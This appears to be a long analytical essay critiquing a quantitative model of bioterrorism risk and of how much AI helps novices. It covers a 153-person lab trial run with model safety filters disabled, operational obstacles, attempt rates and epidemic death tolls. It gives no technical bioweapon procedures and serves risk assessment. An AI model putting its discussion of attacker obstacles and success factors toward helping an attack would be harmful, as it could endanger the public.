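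Much of the evidence on laboratory success rates is old. Since the 1990s, manufacturers have replaced some slow manual work with simple devices, and people can now watch techniques on video. The US National Academies concluded in 2018 that a person with fairly common laboratory skills could reproduce many known viruses. In 2024, AI systems did well on test questions that the virologists who wrote them thought would be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. This suggests the knowledge was easier to find than the virologists believed, though answering a question about a technique is easier than carrying it out.

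Righetti's interviewees ranged from those who thought a biology PhD would struggle with any virus outside their own specialty to those who thought most novices could succeed with online resources. Some pointed out that new students need months to carry out a procedure even under supervision. Others said that people vary a lot and some learn very fast.

Part of the disagreement may arise because the two sides have different people in mind. A professor who says that the typical science graduate would fail implies that L is below 50%. Righetti, who puts L at 1%, already assumes that 99 out of 100 graduates would fail, and the rest still number 200,000. The model depends on how many graduates are unusually able or persistent, and experience with typical students is a poor guide to that. Putting a large number of novices in a laboratory and counting how many succeed would be a better guide.

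### A trial with 153 novices

Until recently, there was no such evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods. In 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Righetti is one of the paper's two senior authors. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters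 switched off. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and could repeat a task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was the share of participants who completed three core tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference of one person that could easily be chance.

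This result surprised most forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. Their overall median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The superforecasters did best, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%. The 12% forecast could still be right, because five successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14% (a 95% interval, calculated by hand). For the AI group, the interval is roughly 2% to 13%, far below the forecast of 27%. The forecasters' clearest mistake was to overestimate how much AI would help.

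The virologists' error is a problem for estimates of L based on expert opinion. If specialists expect 30% of novices to succeed at a task when about 7% do, their estimates for harder tasks could also be too high. Experts also erred in the other direction. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells, one of the core tasks, to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. The other two core tasks were much harder than expected. These results suggest that experts have trouble judging both how much tacit knowledge matters overall and which parts of the work rely on it.

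AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21. The difference in cell growing fell just short of statistical significance among all participants. It was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because attendance was not random and the team tested several outcomes.

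Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. In one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong answers that a novice could not recognise as wrong.

### How large an effect the trial rules out

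Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI raises the success rate of STEM graduates by ten percentage points. The trial found a difference of −1.4 points. A standard 95% interval for small counts, calculated by hand, runs from about −10 to +7 points, and a simpler formula gives −9 to +6. For these tasks and participants, the data are therefore hard to reconcile with a ten-point gain from mid-2025 models, though a five-point gain remains possible.

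The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but the internet group's actual rate was 6.6%. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, an increase close to Righetti's ten points. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence against moderate help, and the interval is more informative.

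Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which uses data from the common tasks to inform estimates for the rare ones. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimated probability that AI helped at all with the full set was 78%. If we apply the core estimate to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the central estimate is a gain of 2 points and the upper limit is a gain of 9. That upper limit is closer to 10 points than the one from the direct comparison. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves somewhat less weight than a planned one.

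The same gain in percentage points is a different ratio depending on the starting rate. A gain of ten points would multiply the trial's 6.6% by about two and a half, but Righetti's 1% by eleven. If the ratio carries over from the trial to the model, even the upper limit of 2.62 would raise L for STEM graduates only from 1% to 2.6%. Nobody knows whether ratios or points carry over better, but mid-2025 models fell short of the ten-point threshold either way.

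### From trial results to L

The trial measured how many people completed the core tasks, not L itself. Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) completed them in eight weeks, yet the survey's median respondent thought that only 0.8% of STEM graduates could produce a known virus in three months. Either the respondents were too pessimistic or the tasks were much easier than the whole job.

The second explanation seems more likely. Hong and colleagues simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, so nobody had to complete a whole project. The participants also worked with a harmless virus that experts rank among the easier ones. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that someone who completed the tasks could run a full project alone.

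Other features made the trial harder than the conditions that L assumes. The 39 sessions totalled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, whereas most novice successes in Righetti's model come from people who persist for a year. Participants could not ask anyone for help or study the subject outside the sessions. The AI group's progress through the smaller steps might have led to more completed tasks in a longer trial.

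The participants were on average less qualified than Righetti's STEM graduates, since four-fifths were undergraduates and 18% came from the humanities or other non-STEM subjects. They were also paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. By contrast, on Righetti's curve, only half of real attackers would still be trying after two months.

This last difference also affects his ten-point scenario. Righetti defines the threshold as a trial in which AI raises the success rate by ten points over three months, and then raises L by the same ten points, from 1% to 11%. Most people in such a trial would stay for the full three months, but on his curve only 32% of attackers would. If AI adds ten points to the success rate of everybody who lasts at least three months, and those who quit earlier still fail, L rises by 3.2 points, to about 4%. If half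 of attackers lasted three months, as the survey medians in his appendix suggest, L would rise by five points. It could still reach 11% if AI also encouraged people to continue or made success possible for those who now give up in the first weeks. Both are plausible, but a trial with paid participants wouldn't reveal either.

Computer-based tests also provide limited evidence about laboratory success, because knowing how to do a task doesn't guarantee being able to do it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices working only on a computer did better with AI than without it on seven of eight sets of tasks. Those with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices weren't getting everything they could out of them. Together with the laboratory trial, these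 results suggest that AI already gives novices much of the written knowledge, and that L now depends more on whether they can apply it with their hands.

Newer models could change these results. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems make far fewer errors in the kind of analysis where their participants' models failed, and they caution against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced AI. After seeing the results, the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents sharply reduced their estimates of how many novices could produce a virus from start to finish. They expected slow progress, predicting that 7% of an AI-assisted group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. However, the institute points out that AI scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than forecasters expected.

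## Operational success and its dependence on laboratory success

The novices in the Boston trial had an equipped laboratory, and nobody was trying to stop them. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a working facility, avoid detection and release the virus. The operational success rate, O, covers these four tasks.

The experts Righetti interviewed mostly thought these obstacles were much easier than the laboratory work. They also said that many lone attackers are incompetent and make practical mistakes. Both can be true, because the few people who could produce a virus are not typical of everyone who might want to. O applies only to those few, which makes it a conditional probability:

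P(both succeed) = P(laboratory success) × P(operational success | laboratory success)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor on the right is L and the second is O. The formula is always exact, but an analyst who replaces the second factor with the success rate of everyone who tries will get the wrong answer. Several experts and superforecasters made this point after reading an earlier draft of Righetti's report, and he raises his estimate for novices to allow for it.

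### What the comparison classes measure

Nobody has a list of people who could have produced a virus but were then stopped by something else. Righetti instead looks at other plots and crimes, and judges whether each is likely to give too high or too low an estimate of O.

| Comparison | Share | What counts as success | Righetti's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 263 of 581 (45%) | Obtaining the weapon | Narrowed down in the next row |
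| Those by individuals seeking biological agents | 10 of 48 (21%) | Obtaining the agent | About 20% |
| Terrorists interested in biological weapons, 20th century | 8 of 14 (57%) | Obtaining the weapon | Too high |
| Lone attackers in two studies | 74% and 79% | Not revealing specific plans | Too high |
| Lone attackers who were eventually arrested | 80% | Staying free for over a year after first preparing | Too high |
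| High-value heists | 18 of 23 (78%) | Completing the theft | Too high |
| Terrorist attacks in Europe and the US | 25% and 11% | Killing anyone | Too low |
| Plots against US presidents since 1945 | 2 of 32 (6%) | Injuring the target | Too low |
| Surveyed experts on STEM graduates | 10% (median) | Obtaining one key material, with no mandatory checks | Too low |

The 10 cases out of 48 seem the closest match because they involve individuals and biology. But only 13 of the 48 involved anything other than toxins, which are poisons made by living things and don't spread from person to person. With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, at about 12% to 34% (calculated by hand). The figure also covers everyone who tried to obtain an agent, including people who failed because they lacked the technical skill, whom O should exclude.

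The studies of lone attackers measure how often they kept their plans secret. Schuurman and colleagues found that 26% revealed specific intentions, and Ellis and colleagues found that 21% shared some details. Righetti treats the remaining 74% to 79% as an upper limit on O, because an attacker who keeps a secret can still fail in other ways. Hamm and Spaaij used a broader definition of a leak and found that 76% leaked something. If every such leak led to failure, the upper limit would be 24%, so it varies by a factor of about three depending on how a leak is defined.

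Righetti also calculates the chance of overcoming all four obstacles. He uses the same method for assessing human error as he did for laboratory work, which gives a failure rate of about 30% for new and complex problems. If each obstacle is one such problem and the four are independent, the chance is (1 − 0.3)⁴, or about 24%.

That estimate is close to the 21% from past plots, but it depends on choices he could easily have made differently. His appendix lists three main challenges instead of four, which would give 34%. He uses the same method to get a 16% failure rate for complex laboratory tasks, and at that rate the chance of getting past four obstacles would be 50%. He also rates all four obstacles as medium difficulty or easier, yet gives each one the method's highest failure rate.

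### Missing plots

Databases of plots contain only plots that someone noticed and recorded. Righetti expects them to overrepresent successes, because a finished weapon is easier to notice than an abandoned attempt. American state and local police don't have to report every ideologically motivated crime they stop, and they may prefer not to publicise some cases. For one toxin, public records show about eight US incidents this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it.

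If there were really 96 cases rather than the 48 recorded, and all the unrecorded ones failed, the success rate would be 10% instead of 21%. The database probably also misses some successes, because it would not include someone who obtained an agent, never used it and never told anyone. Adding five such people would raise the rate from 10 in 48 to 15 in 53, or 28%. Most of the other comparisons have similar gaps. The figure for lone attackers who stayed free for over a year includes only people whom the police eventually arrested. The heists are case studies of sophisticated crimes, and Righetti suspects that their selection favours successful ones.

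Missing failures raise the estimated success rate and lower the estimated attempt rate. If 48 failed attempts are missing, the records contain half the true number of attempts, and the success rate calculated from them is twice the true rate. Multiplying the two still gives the correct number of successes, ten. An analyst who corrected the attempts to 96 but kept the 21% success rate would get about 20.

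### Why the two success rates are linked

A made-up population shows how much it can matter that O is conditional on laboratory success. Suppose 10,000 people try, 1,000 of them skilled and 9,000 unskilled. Suppose also that, within each group, success outside the laboratory is independent of success in it.

| | Skilled | Unskilled | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
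| Laboratory success rate | 50% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Operational success rate | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| Succeed in the laboratory | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| Succeed at both | 400 | 9 | 409 |

Multiplying the average laboratory success rate, 5.9%, by the average operational success rate, 17%, gives 1%, or about 100 people. The true number is 409, because most of those who succeed in the laboratory are skilled, and skilled people usually overcome the other obstacles too. Among the 590 who succeed in the laboratory, the operational success rate is 69%, four times the average for everyone.

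The effect disappears if laboratory success is a matter of luck. If everyone had a 5.9% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, whatever their skill, 59 skilled and 531 unskilled people would succeed. About 47 of the skilled and 53 of the unskilled would also succeed outside it, for a total of 100, as the averages predict. Righetti also cautions that if laboratory success is mostly luck, we can infer little or nothing from it about what a person can do elsewhere.

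Laboratory success probably depends on skill, persistence and luck. Persistence could raise or lower the chance of operational success, because people who keep trying for a year may also plan more carefully, but others have a year to notice them.

Dividing people into groups removes part of the problem. In the made-up population, multiplying the rates separately for skilled and unskilled people gives the correct 409. Righetti's three groups help somewhat, but his 20 million STEM graduates vary greatly, and he thinks only 1% of them could produce a virus. Those few are probably unusual in other ways too. Among people with doctorates, one in five could do it, so those who succeed in the laboratory are less unusual within their group and the correction should be smaller. Righetti makes the correction by judgement, raising his estimate from about 20% for novices in general (with a range from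 10% to 60%) to 50% for those who could do the laboratory work.

### Longer chains of steps

The error grows quickly with the number of steps in a model. In the next table, one person in ten is skilled and has a 95% chance of passing each step, while everyone else has a 50% chance, so the average chance of passing a single step is 54.5%.

| Number of steps | Multiplying the averages | True share who pass every step |
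|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 0.23% | 6.1% |

The mistake hardly matters with two steps, but with ten it makes the result 26 times too low. After nine steps, 97% of the people remaining are skilled, so the chance of passing the tenth is 94%. A forecaster asked only about the tenth step would say 54.5% if they pictured an average member of the original group.

Righetti's four operational obstacles form a chain of this type. He gets 24% by assuming that getting past one obstacle doesn't change the chance of getting past the others. If the same people always got past all four, the answer would be 70%, even with the same 30% failure rate at each. Righetti says he wants to avoid the mistake of treating linked obstacles as independent, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy".

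The number of steps also depends partly on how someone chooses to describe the work. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) rates plans written by a language model by multiplying the success probabilities of all their steps. It estimates each probability statistically from the 20 most similar pieces of text. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, has a 12% chance overall. Describing the same work in 40 steps, with each estimate still at 90%, would lower the overall chance to 1.5%. To keep it at 12%, each smaller step would need about a 95% chance. Each probability would also have to apply to a person who had completed all the earlier steps.

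*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* builds in that second requirement. Its model defines the chance of passing each stage as conditional on having passed the earlier ones, and estimates it separately for attackers at different levels of ability. The paper gives another reason why a simple product can be too low, which is that some stages offer alternative routes. If a stage has three routes that each work 30% of the time and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 66%. But a person who fails at one route may be more likely to fail at the others, so the true figure is probably between 30% and 66%.

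### Counting the same difficulty twice

An analyst can also underestimate the overall success rate by counting laboratory failures twice. Suppose 10% of the people who try can do the laboratory work and half of those overcome the other obstacles, so that 5% succeed overall. If the analyst took that 5% from a database of such attempts, used it as O, and multiplied it by an L of 10%, the result would be 0.5%, a tenth of the correct figure.

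The 21% from past plots may have this problem, since some of the plotters lacked the technical skill. If only 40% of them could have managed the technical part, the success rate at everything else would be 52%. Nobody knows the real share, but any share below 100% raises the estimate of O. Righetti makes a similar point about terrorist attacks that kill nobody, some of which fail for technical reasons.

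Other inputs in the model can also overlap with O. The actor count already leaves out people who couldn't pay for equipment, so cost shouldn't also lower O. O already covers whether the release succeeds, and Righetti defines the escalation probability as applying only after a successful release. An expert who gave a low escalation probability because attackers might fail to release the virus would be counting that obstacle twice.

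### Three different values for O

Righetti gives three different values for novices: 50% in his text, 33% in his executive summary, and 26% (with a range from 10% to 70%) in his later tables. His appendix on operational success discusses the obstacles but gives no final number, and in another appendix he says only that the estimate is a subjective judgement.

These are success rates, despite the "caught or stopped" label, as the headcounts show. Righetti estimates that of the 33,000 people with doctorates who could produce a virus, 22,000 (67%) could also overcome the other obstacles. If 67% were caught or stopped, only 11,000 would be left.

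Two of the three values for novices may be different averages of the same range. A lognormal distribution with 90% of its probability between 10% and 70% has a median of 26% and a mean of about 32%, close to the summary's 33%. The headcounts imply success rates of 40% for STEM graduates (250,000 reduced to 100,000) and 38% for everyone else (130,000 reduced to 49,000). These rates are close to 37.5%, the mean over the same range of a beta distribution, which Righetti uses for shares. His three final headcounts look like means and the total beneath them looks like a median, which would also explain why the headcounts add up to 171,000 but the total is 89,000. Different averages don't explain the 50% in the text.

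The next table shows how much the choice matters. All other inputs are the point values from his executive summary. In his AI scenario, L rises to 40% for people with doctorates, 11% for STEM graduates and 1% for everyone else, and the attempt rate doubles for the two groups of novices.

| O for novices | Capable people, baseline | Chance of an epidemic per year, baseline | Chance of an epidemic per year, AI scenario |
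|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 124,000 | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| 33% | 152,000 | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 220,000 | 0.20% | 2.0% |

Increasing the figure from 26% to 50% raises the number of capable people by 77% but the baseline risk by only 24%, because most of that risk comes from people with doctorates. In the AI scenario, novices account for most of the risk, so the same change raises it by 73%. The ratio of AI-scenario risk to baseline risk therefore rises from 7 to nearly 10. Righetti's result for the AI scenario, 1.05%, is closest to the row for 26%. His expert reviewers favor lower figures for people without a science degree, with a median range of 5.5% to 40%.

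Righetti keeps O the same in both scenarios because he expects two effects to cancel out. AI would help people overcome the operational obstacles, but it would also let less exceptional people through the laboratory stage. The second effect can be large. If AI raised the laboratory success rate of the unskilled people in the made-up population from 1% to 11%, the number who succeed in the laboratory would rise from 590 to 1,490, but the number who succeed at both stages would rise only from 409 to 499, so O would fall from 69% to 33%. To keep O at 69%, AI would also have to raise the unskilled group's operational success rate from 10% to 64%.

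The scenario assumes that AI helps substantially with planning, and Righetti's STEM graduates may differ from one another less sharply than these two groups do. But if the two effects didn't cancel and O for novices fell from 26% to 13%, the yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

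## Attempt rates and the size of an epidemic

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could carry out an attack today if they chose to. Nearly all of them never will, so to estimate the risk we have to multiply that number by the share who would try. We should expect a successful release about every 11 years if one in a million of them tries each year, and about every 1,100 years if one in a hundred million does.

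The attempt rate, R, is that share. An attempt means about a month of effort, so it isn't enough to say on a survey that a pandemic would be good for the planet, or to be willing to press a button that would start one.

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per million people per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 90% credible interval for R | 0.03–3 | 0.003–0.3 | 0.003–0.3 |
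| Chance of a successful release per year | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Righetti puts the chance of a successful release at about 1% a year for all three groups together, with a range from 0.1% to 8%. His intervals for R span a factor of 100, wider than those for the headcounts or either success rate.

### Deriving a rate from other kinds of violence

Nobody knows how many people have spent a month trying to start an epidemic, so Righetti looks at events that are easier to count. The table gives the rates from his appendix, converted to attempts per million people per year.

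| Comparison | Cases | Rate | Righetti's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with a degree who sought a biological agent other than a toxin | about 6.5 in 30 years | 0.01 | About right |
| Past plotters with a degree who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could | about 2.5 in 54 years | 0.002 | Labelled a minimum, described as a maximum |
| STEM graduates with a wish to kill on a vast scale | 0.5–3 in 20 years | 0.001–0.007 | Minimum |
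| Plots to kill a US president | 32 since 1945 | 0.0025 | Close to his best guess |
| Public mass shootings in the US | 158 in 43 years | 0.015 | More than ten times too high |
| Airline pilots who tried to crash a full plane | 6 in 54 years | 0.3 | More than ten times too high |
| Americans acting on extreme beliefs | none counted | 0.0005 | Minimum |
| Survey answers for STEM graduates | none counted | 0.1 | Maximum |

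The estimate from beliefs relies on several guesses. Righetti compares the sizes of online communities and estimates that about 450,000 Americans hold beliefs that could justify causing an epidemic, such as a hatred of humanity, and that about 27,000 of them support an extreme version. To judge how many would act, he looks at other movements. Each year, about 1 in 6,000 Americans who thought suicide bombing could be justified joined a foreign jihadist group, and there was about 1 far-right killing for every 650,000 people who thought political murder could be justified. He then assumes that 10–50% of violent attempts by people with these beliefs would aim to cause an epidemic. The median result is one attempt every ten years in the United States. He treats this as a minimum because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people who have none.

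He treats the answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey as a maximum because some seem absurdly high. Two respondents answered 1 in 1,000, which would mean 150 attempts a year from the 150,000 people with doctorates alone.

In his main text, Righetti estimates about 0.01 attempts per million people per year from the cases involving weapons of mass destruction, and about 0.1 from the comparison with other violence. His final figure for STEM graduates, 0.03, is midway between them on a logarithmic scale. Both estimates appear to be mistaken. For the first, he treats two cases in 30 years as two in 200 million person-years, but 20 million graduates over 30 years make 600 million person-years, which gives 0.003. For the second, he writes 32 presidential plots per 400 million person-years. His appendix correctly gives one plot per 400 million, because the 32 plots occurred among about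 175 million adults over nearly 80 years, or 14 billion person-years.

With both corrected, the midpoint is about 0.003, a tenth of his estimate and the bottom of his range. His appendix gives an even lower overall rate of 0.001. If R were ten times lower for all three groups, the baseline chance of an epidemic would fall from 0.17% to 0.017% a year.

His figure of 0.03 also implies that STEM graduates around the world try to cause an epidemic twice as often, per person, as Americans commit public mass shootings. He thinks epidemic terrorism is less than a tenth as common as mass shootings, which is compatible with that rate only if most attempts leave no trace.

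### Unrecorded plots, waves and imitation

Many attempts probably go unrecorded. A mass shooting always makes the news, but somebody who works on a virus for six weeks and gives up may never tell anyone. On Righetti's persistence curve, two-thirds of attempts end within three months. If the true number of epidemic plots were about 30 times the recorded number, as specialists think it is for the toxin in the previous section, the corrected rate of 0.003 would rise to about 0.1. Righetti's estimate of 0.03 is ten times the corrected rate, so it is defensible if there are about nine unrecorded attempts for every recorded one.

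It is also debatable which cases belong in the count. Among the past plotters, Rose Hadshar found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Aum Shinrikyo is too large a group for the model. The evidence about lone attackers is thinner than a count of two or three suggests, though this doesn't show that they are less willing.

Even with an agreed list, two cases are too few to estimate the attempt rate precisely. A count of two is compatible with a long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2 cases per period of the same length (a 95% interval, calculated by hand). This 30-fold range assumes that attempts occur independently and at a constant rate.

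Terrorist attacks can come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and that people with no ties to a group carried out half of them. Suppose nine decades out of ten average 0.1 attempts each, and the tenth has a wave and averages one. The long-run average is 0.19 per decade. But three decades of records have a 73% chance of missing every wave, and an analyst who relied on records that missed them would probably estimate about half the true rate.

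Imitation can start a wave of attempts. Some studies suggest that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them, and a widely reported biological plot could have the same effect. But COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more appealing to al-Qaeda or Islamic State, and one of Righetti's reviewers expected the pandemic to put people off such weapons.

### Whether experts are more likely to try

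None of the comparisons gives a separate rate for people with doctorates. Righetti assumes these people try ten times as often as STEM graduates, partly because the survey's respondents thought the difference was even larger. Several of his interviewees also argued that experts are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. The main suspect in the 2001 letter attacks was a specialist in the agent used. One such case among 150,000 people over 30 years would be a rate of 0.2 per million per year, close to Righetti's 0.3. However, those letters could not have started an epidemic.

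Four of his reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, for reasons such as higher incomes and less religious extremism, while two thought the opposite. If people with doctorates made attempts only as often as STEM graduates, at 0.03 per million, the baseline yearly chance of an epidemic would fall from 0.17% to 0.065%.

### The dispute about intent

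Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that very few people want to cause an epidemic, but they disagreed about why attempts have been so rare.

One explanation is that hardly anyone wants this kind of weapon. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, which they can get more easily with a bomb or an assassination. An epidemic would also kill people on the attacker's own side, and al-Qaeda and Islamic State both directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. Ackerman and Pinson, whose work Righetti cites, found that lone attackers usually choose simple plots. The scale and complexity of the September 11 plan at first put off even al-Qaeda's leaders. If this explanation is right, making the laboratory work easier would change little, because the people who could then do it still wouldn't want to.

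The other explanation is that difficulty has put people off. Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been available to them. Lone attackers have fewer allies to protect, so they may be more willing to kill indiscriminately. The researcher Phil Torres found members of some online communities discussing disease as a way to reduce the human population. Some attackers might prefer an unprecedented weapon because it would be more shocking. Several interviewees thought an attempt could plausibly happen once in a generation.

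The essay *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* takes the second view. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people, but the essay argues that future attacks could be far worse, because a wider range of people would try as attacks come to require less knowledge, talent and motivation and fewer resources. It makes sense to include motivation, since a two-year project requires more of it than a two-month one. Someone with a weak or passing wish to do harm might start the shorter project.

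The history of attacks doesn't settle the dispute. Righetti estimates that 22,000 people with doctorates could carry out an attack, which makes 660,000 person-years over three decades. At his rate of 0.3 successful releases per million person-years, the chance of seeing none in that period is 82%. At 3 per million, the top of his range, it is still 14%. Fewer people had the skills in earlier decades, so the lack of past attacks is even weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

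### How attempts may rise with success rates

Suppose there are two possible explanations for why STEM graduates try to cause an epidemic at a rate of 0.03 per million. Either only that many want to, or ten times as many want to but nine out of ten decide it's too hard. Both explanations predict the same history as long as L stays at 1%.

If L rises to 11%, the number of successful releases depends heavily on whether R rises too. If R stays at 0.03, STEM graduates would carry out about 0.02 successful releases a year, up from 0.002 today. If R rises to 0.3 because the difficulty no longer deters anyone, they would carry out 0.2 a year, or one every five years. A long period without attacks while success is difficult is therefore weak evidence about how many attacks to expect when it is easier.

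Righetti expects R to rise somewhat with L. He argues that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. In his AI scenario, he raises R for STEM graduates from 0.03 to 0.06 when L rises elevenfold.

His own estimates for different groups suggest a stronger link. In these estimates, people with doctorates succeed 20 times as often as STEM graduates and try 10 times as often. If R followed the same pattern within the STEM group, an elevenfold rise in L would raise R about sixfold, to 0.19. Success rates probably don't explain the whole difference between the groups, though, and the tenfold gap in attempts is itself a judgement. Even so, it is hard to see why R should only double, and the assumed increase in R affects any conclusion about AI.

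In Righetti's simulations, the two rates interact strongly. Raising only L for STEM graduates to 10% leaves deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only R for the same group to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both to those levels takes deaths above 100,000 a year.

Keeping R fixed in an estimate of bioterrorism risk would mean assuming that the first explanation is correct. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) advises that estimating AI's effect on an input adds little when that input is already well known, and one of its examples is a frequency of attempts that depends on things other than AI capability. Following this advice would save effort in a field where attackers are numerous and already active.

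Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold increase in success from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. In Righetti's baseline, multiplying L by five for both groups without doctorates, with R unchanged, raises the risk by a factor of 2.2. The forecast is therefore close to the model's result when R doesn't respond to L. We can't be sure the forecasters assumed this, because the outbreaks they were considering could have other human causes, such as laboratory accidents, which more capable novices would hardly affect.

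R also depends on what people believe about their chances, and those beliefs may be wrong. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) write that headlines about AI give the impression that sophisticated biological weapons are within reach of anyone who wants to cause harm. If potential attackers believed those headlines, R could rise even if L did not change.

### The chance that a release causes an epidemic

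A released virus may fail to spread. Righetti estimates the escalation probability, E, by multiplying three judgements. He gives a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that could, and an 80% chance that it then spreads despite countermeasures. He rounds the product, 16%, up to 20% and gives a range of 10% to 40%. He relies heavily on private conversations with experts and leaves out details for security reasons.

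The first of these judgements, unlike the other two, concerns a fact that is the same for every attacker. If no known design could cause an epidemic, E is zero however many people try. If some could, E is 40% (50% × 80%). The 16% figure is an average of the two cases and matches neither. The survey's respondents were divided in much the same way, with answers clustered near each end of the scale, though some seem to have misunderstood the question. Righetti gives their answers little weight.

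He uses the same value of E for all three groups. The median expert and the median superforecaster among his reviewers both thought E should differ between groups, as it would if experts were better at choosing a virus.

### How many people an epidemic kills

No one has yet caused an epidemic deliberately, so Righetti bases the damages, D, on natural ones. An attacker might choose the easiest virus to make rather than the deadliest, which would lower the toll. But an attacker also wants to cause harm, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely. Righetti treats these opposing differences as a reason to keep using natural epidemics as a guide.

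Most natural epidemics that pass the threshold of 10,000 deaths are fairly small, and a few are enormous. Marani and colleagues, one of Righetti's main sources, studied epidemics since 1600 and found that their severity follows a Pareto distribution. In its simplest form, the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people is:

P(deaths > x) = (10,000 ÷ x)ᵃ

The exponent a sets how quickly large epidemics become rare. If a is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an epidemic of at least that size about a third as likely. When a is 1 or less, the average death toll is infinite unless we set a maximum, and the choice of maximum largely determines the average.

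| Largest epidemic allowed | Median deaths | Mean deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 38,000 | 320,000 |
| 100 million | 39,000 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 40,000 | 3.2 million |

The median hardly changes, but the mean rises tenfold. With a maximum of one billion, fewer than 1% of epidemics kill more than 100 million people, yet they account for 69% of all deaths.

Righetti compares several estimates based on real data, most of which put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Whether an analyst includes epidemics that large, which have almost never happened, can therefore change the expected number of deaths by a factor of about four.

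The sources also measure different things. Marani and colleagues report an average of 2.2 million deaths per year of an epidemic. Glennerster and colleagues adjusted that work by using modern data and removing the most extreme events, and report 1.5 million. Righetti doubles both figures, assuming that an epidemic lasts two years. Fan and colleagues give about 20 million deaths per event, based on pandemics in the 20th century. The estimates depend on the counting method too. For COVID-19, Marani and colleagues use the 2.5 million deaths recorded in the first 72 weeks, whereas Righetti puts excess deaths over three years at 20 million.

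His final estimate is 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal distribution with that range has a mean of 2.7 million and a median of 1 million. Under that distribution, an epidemic has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing more than 100 million people, so such extreme cases add little to his average. His average is still higher than the averages that exclude those cases because he treats an epidemic of a million deaths as typical, while most natural epidemics are much smaller.

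He warned his reviewers about tails with an example in which an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. He gave the average as 1.4 million and attributed two-thirds of it to the worst case. The correct average is 1.05 million, and the worst case accounts for 96% of it, which strengthens his point.

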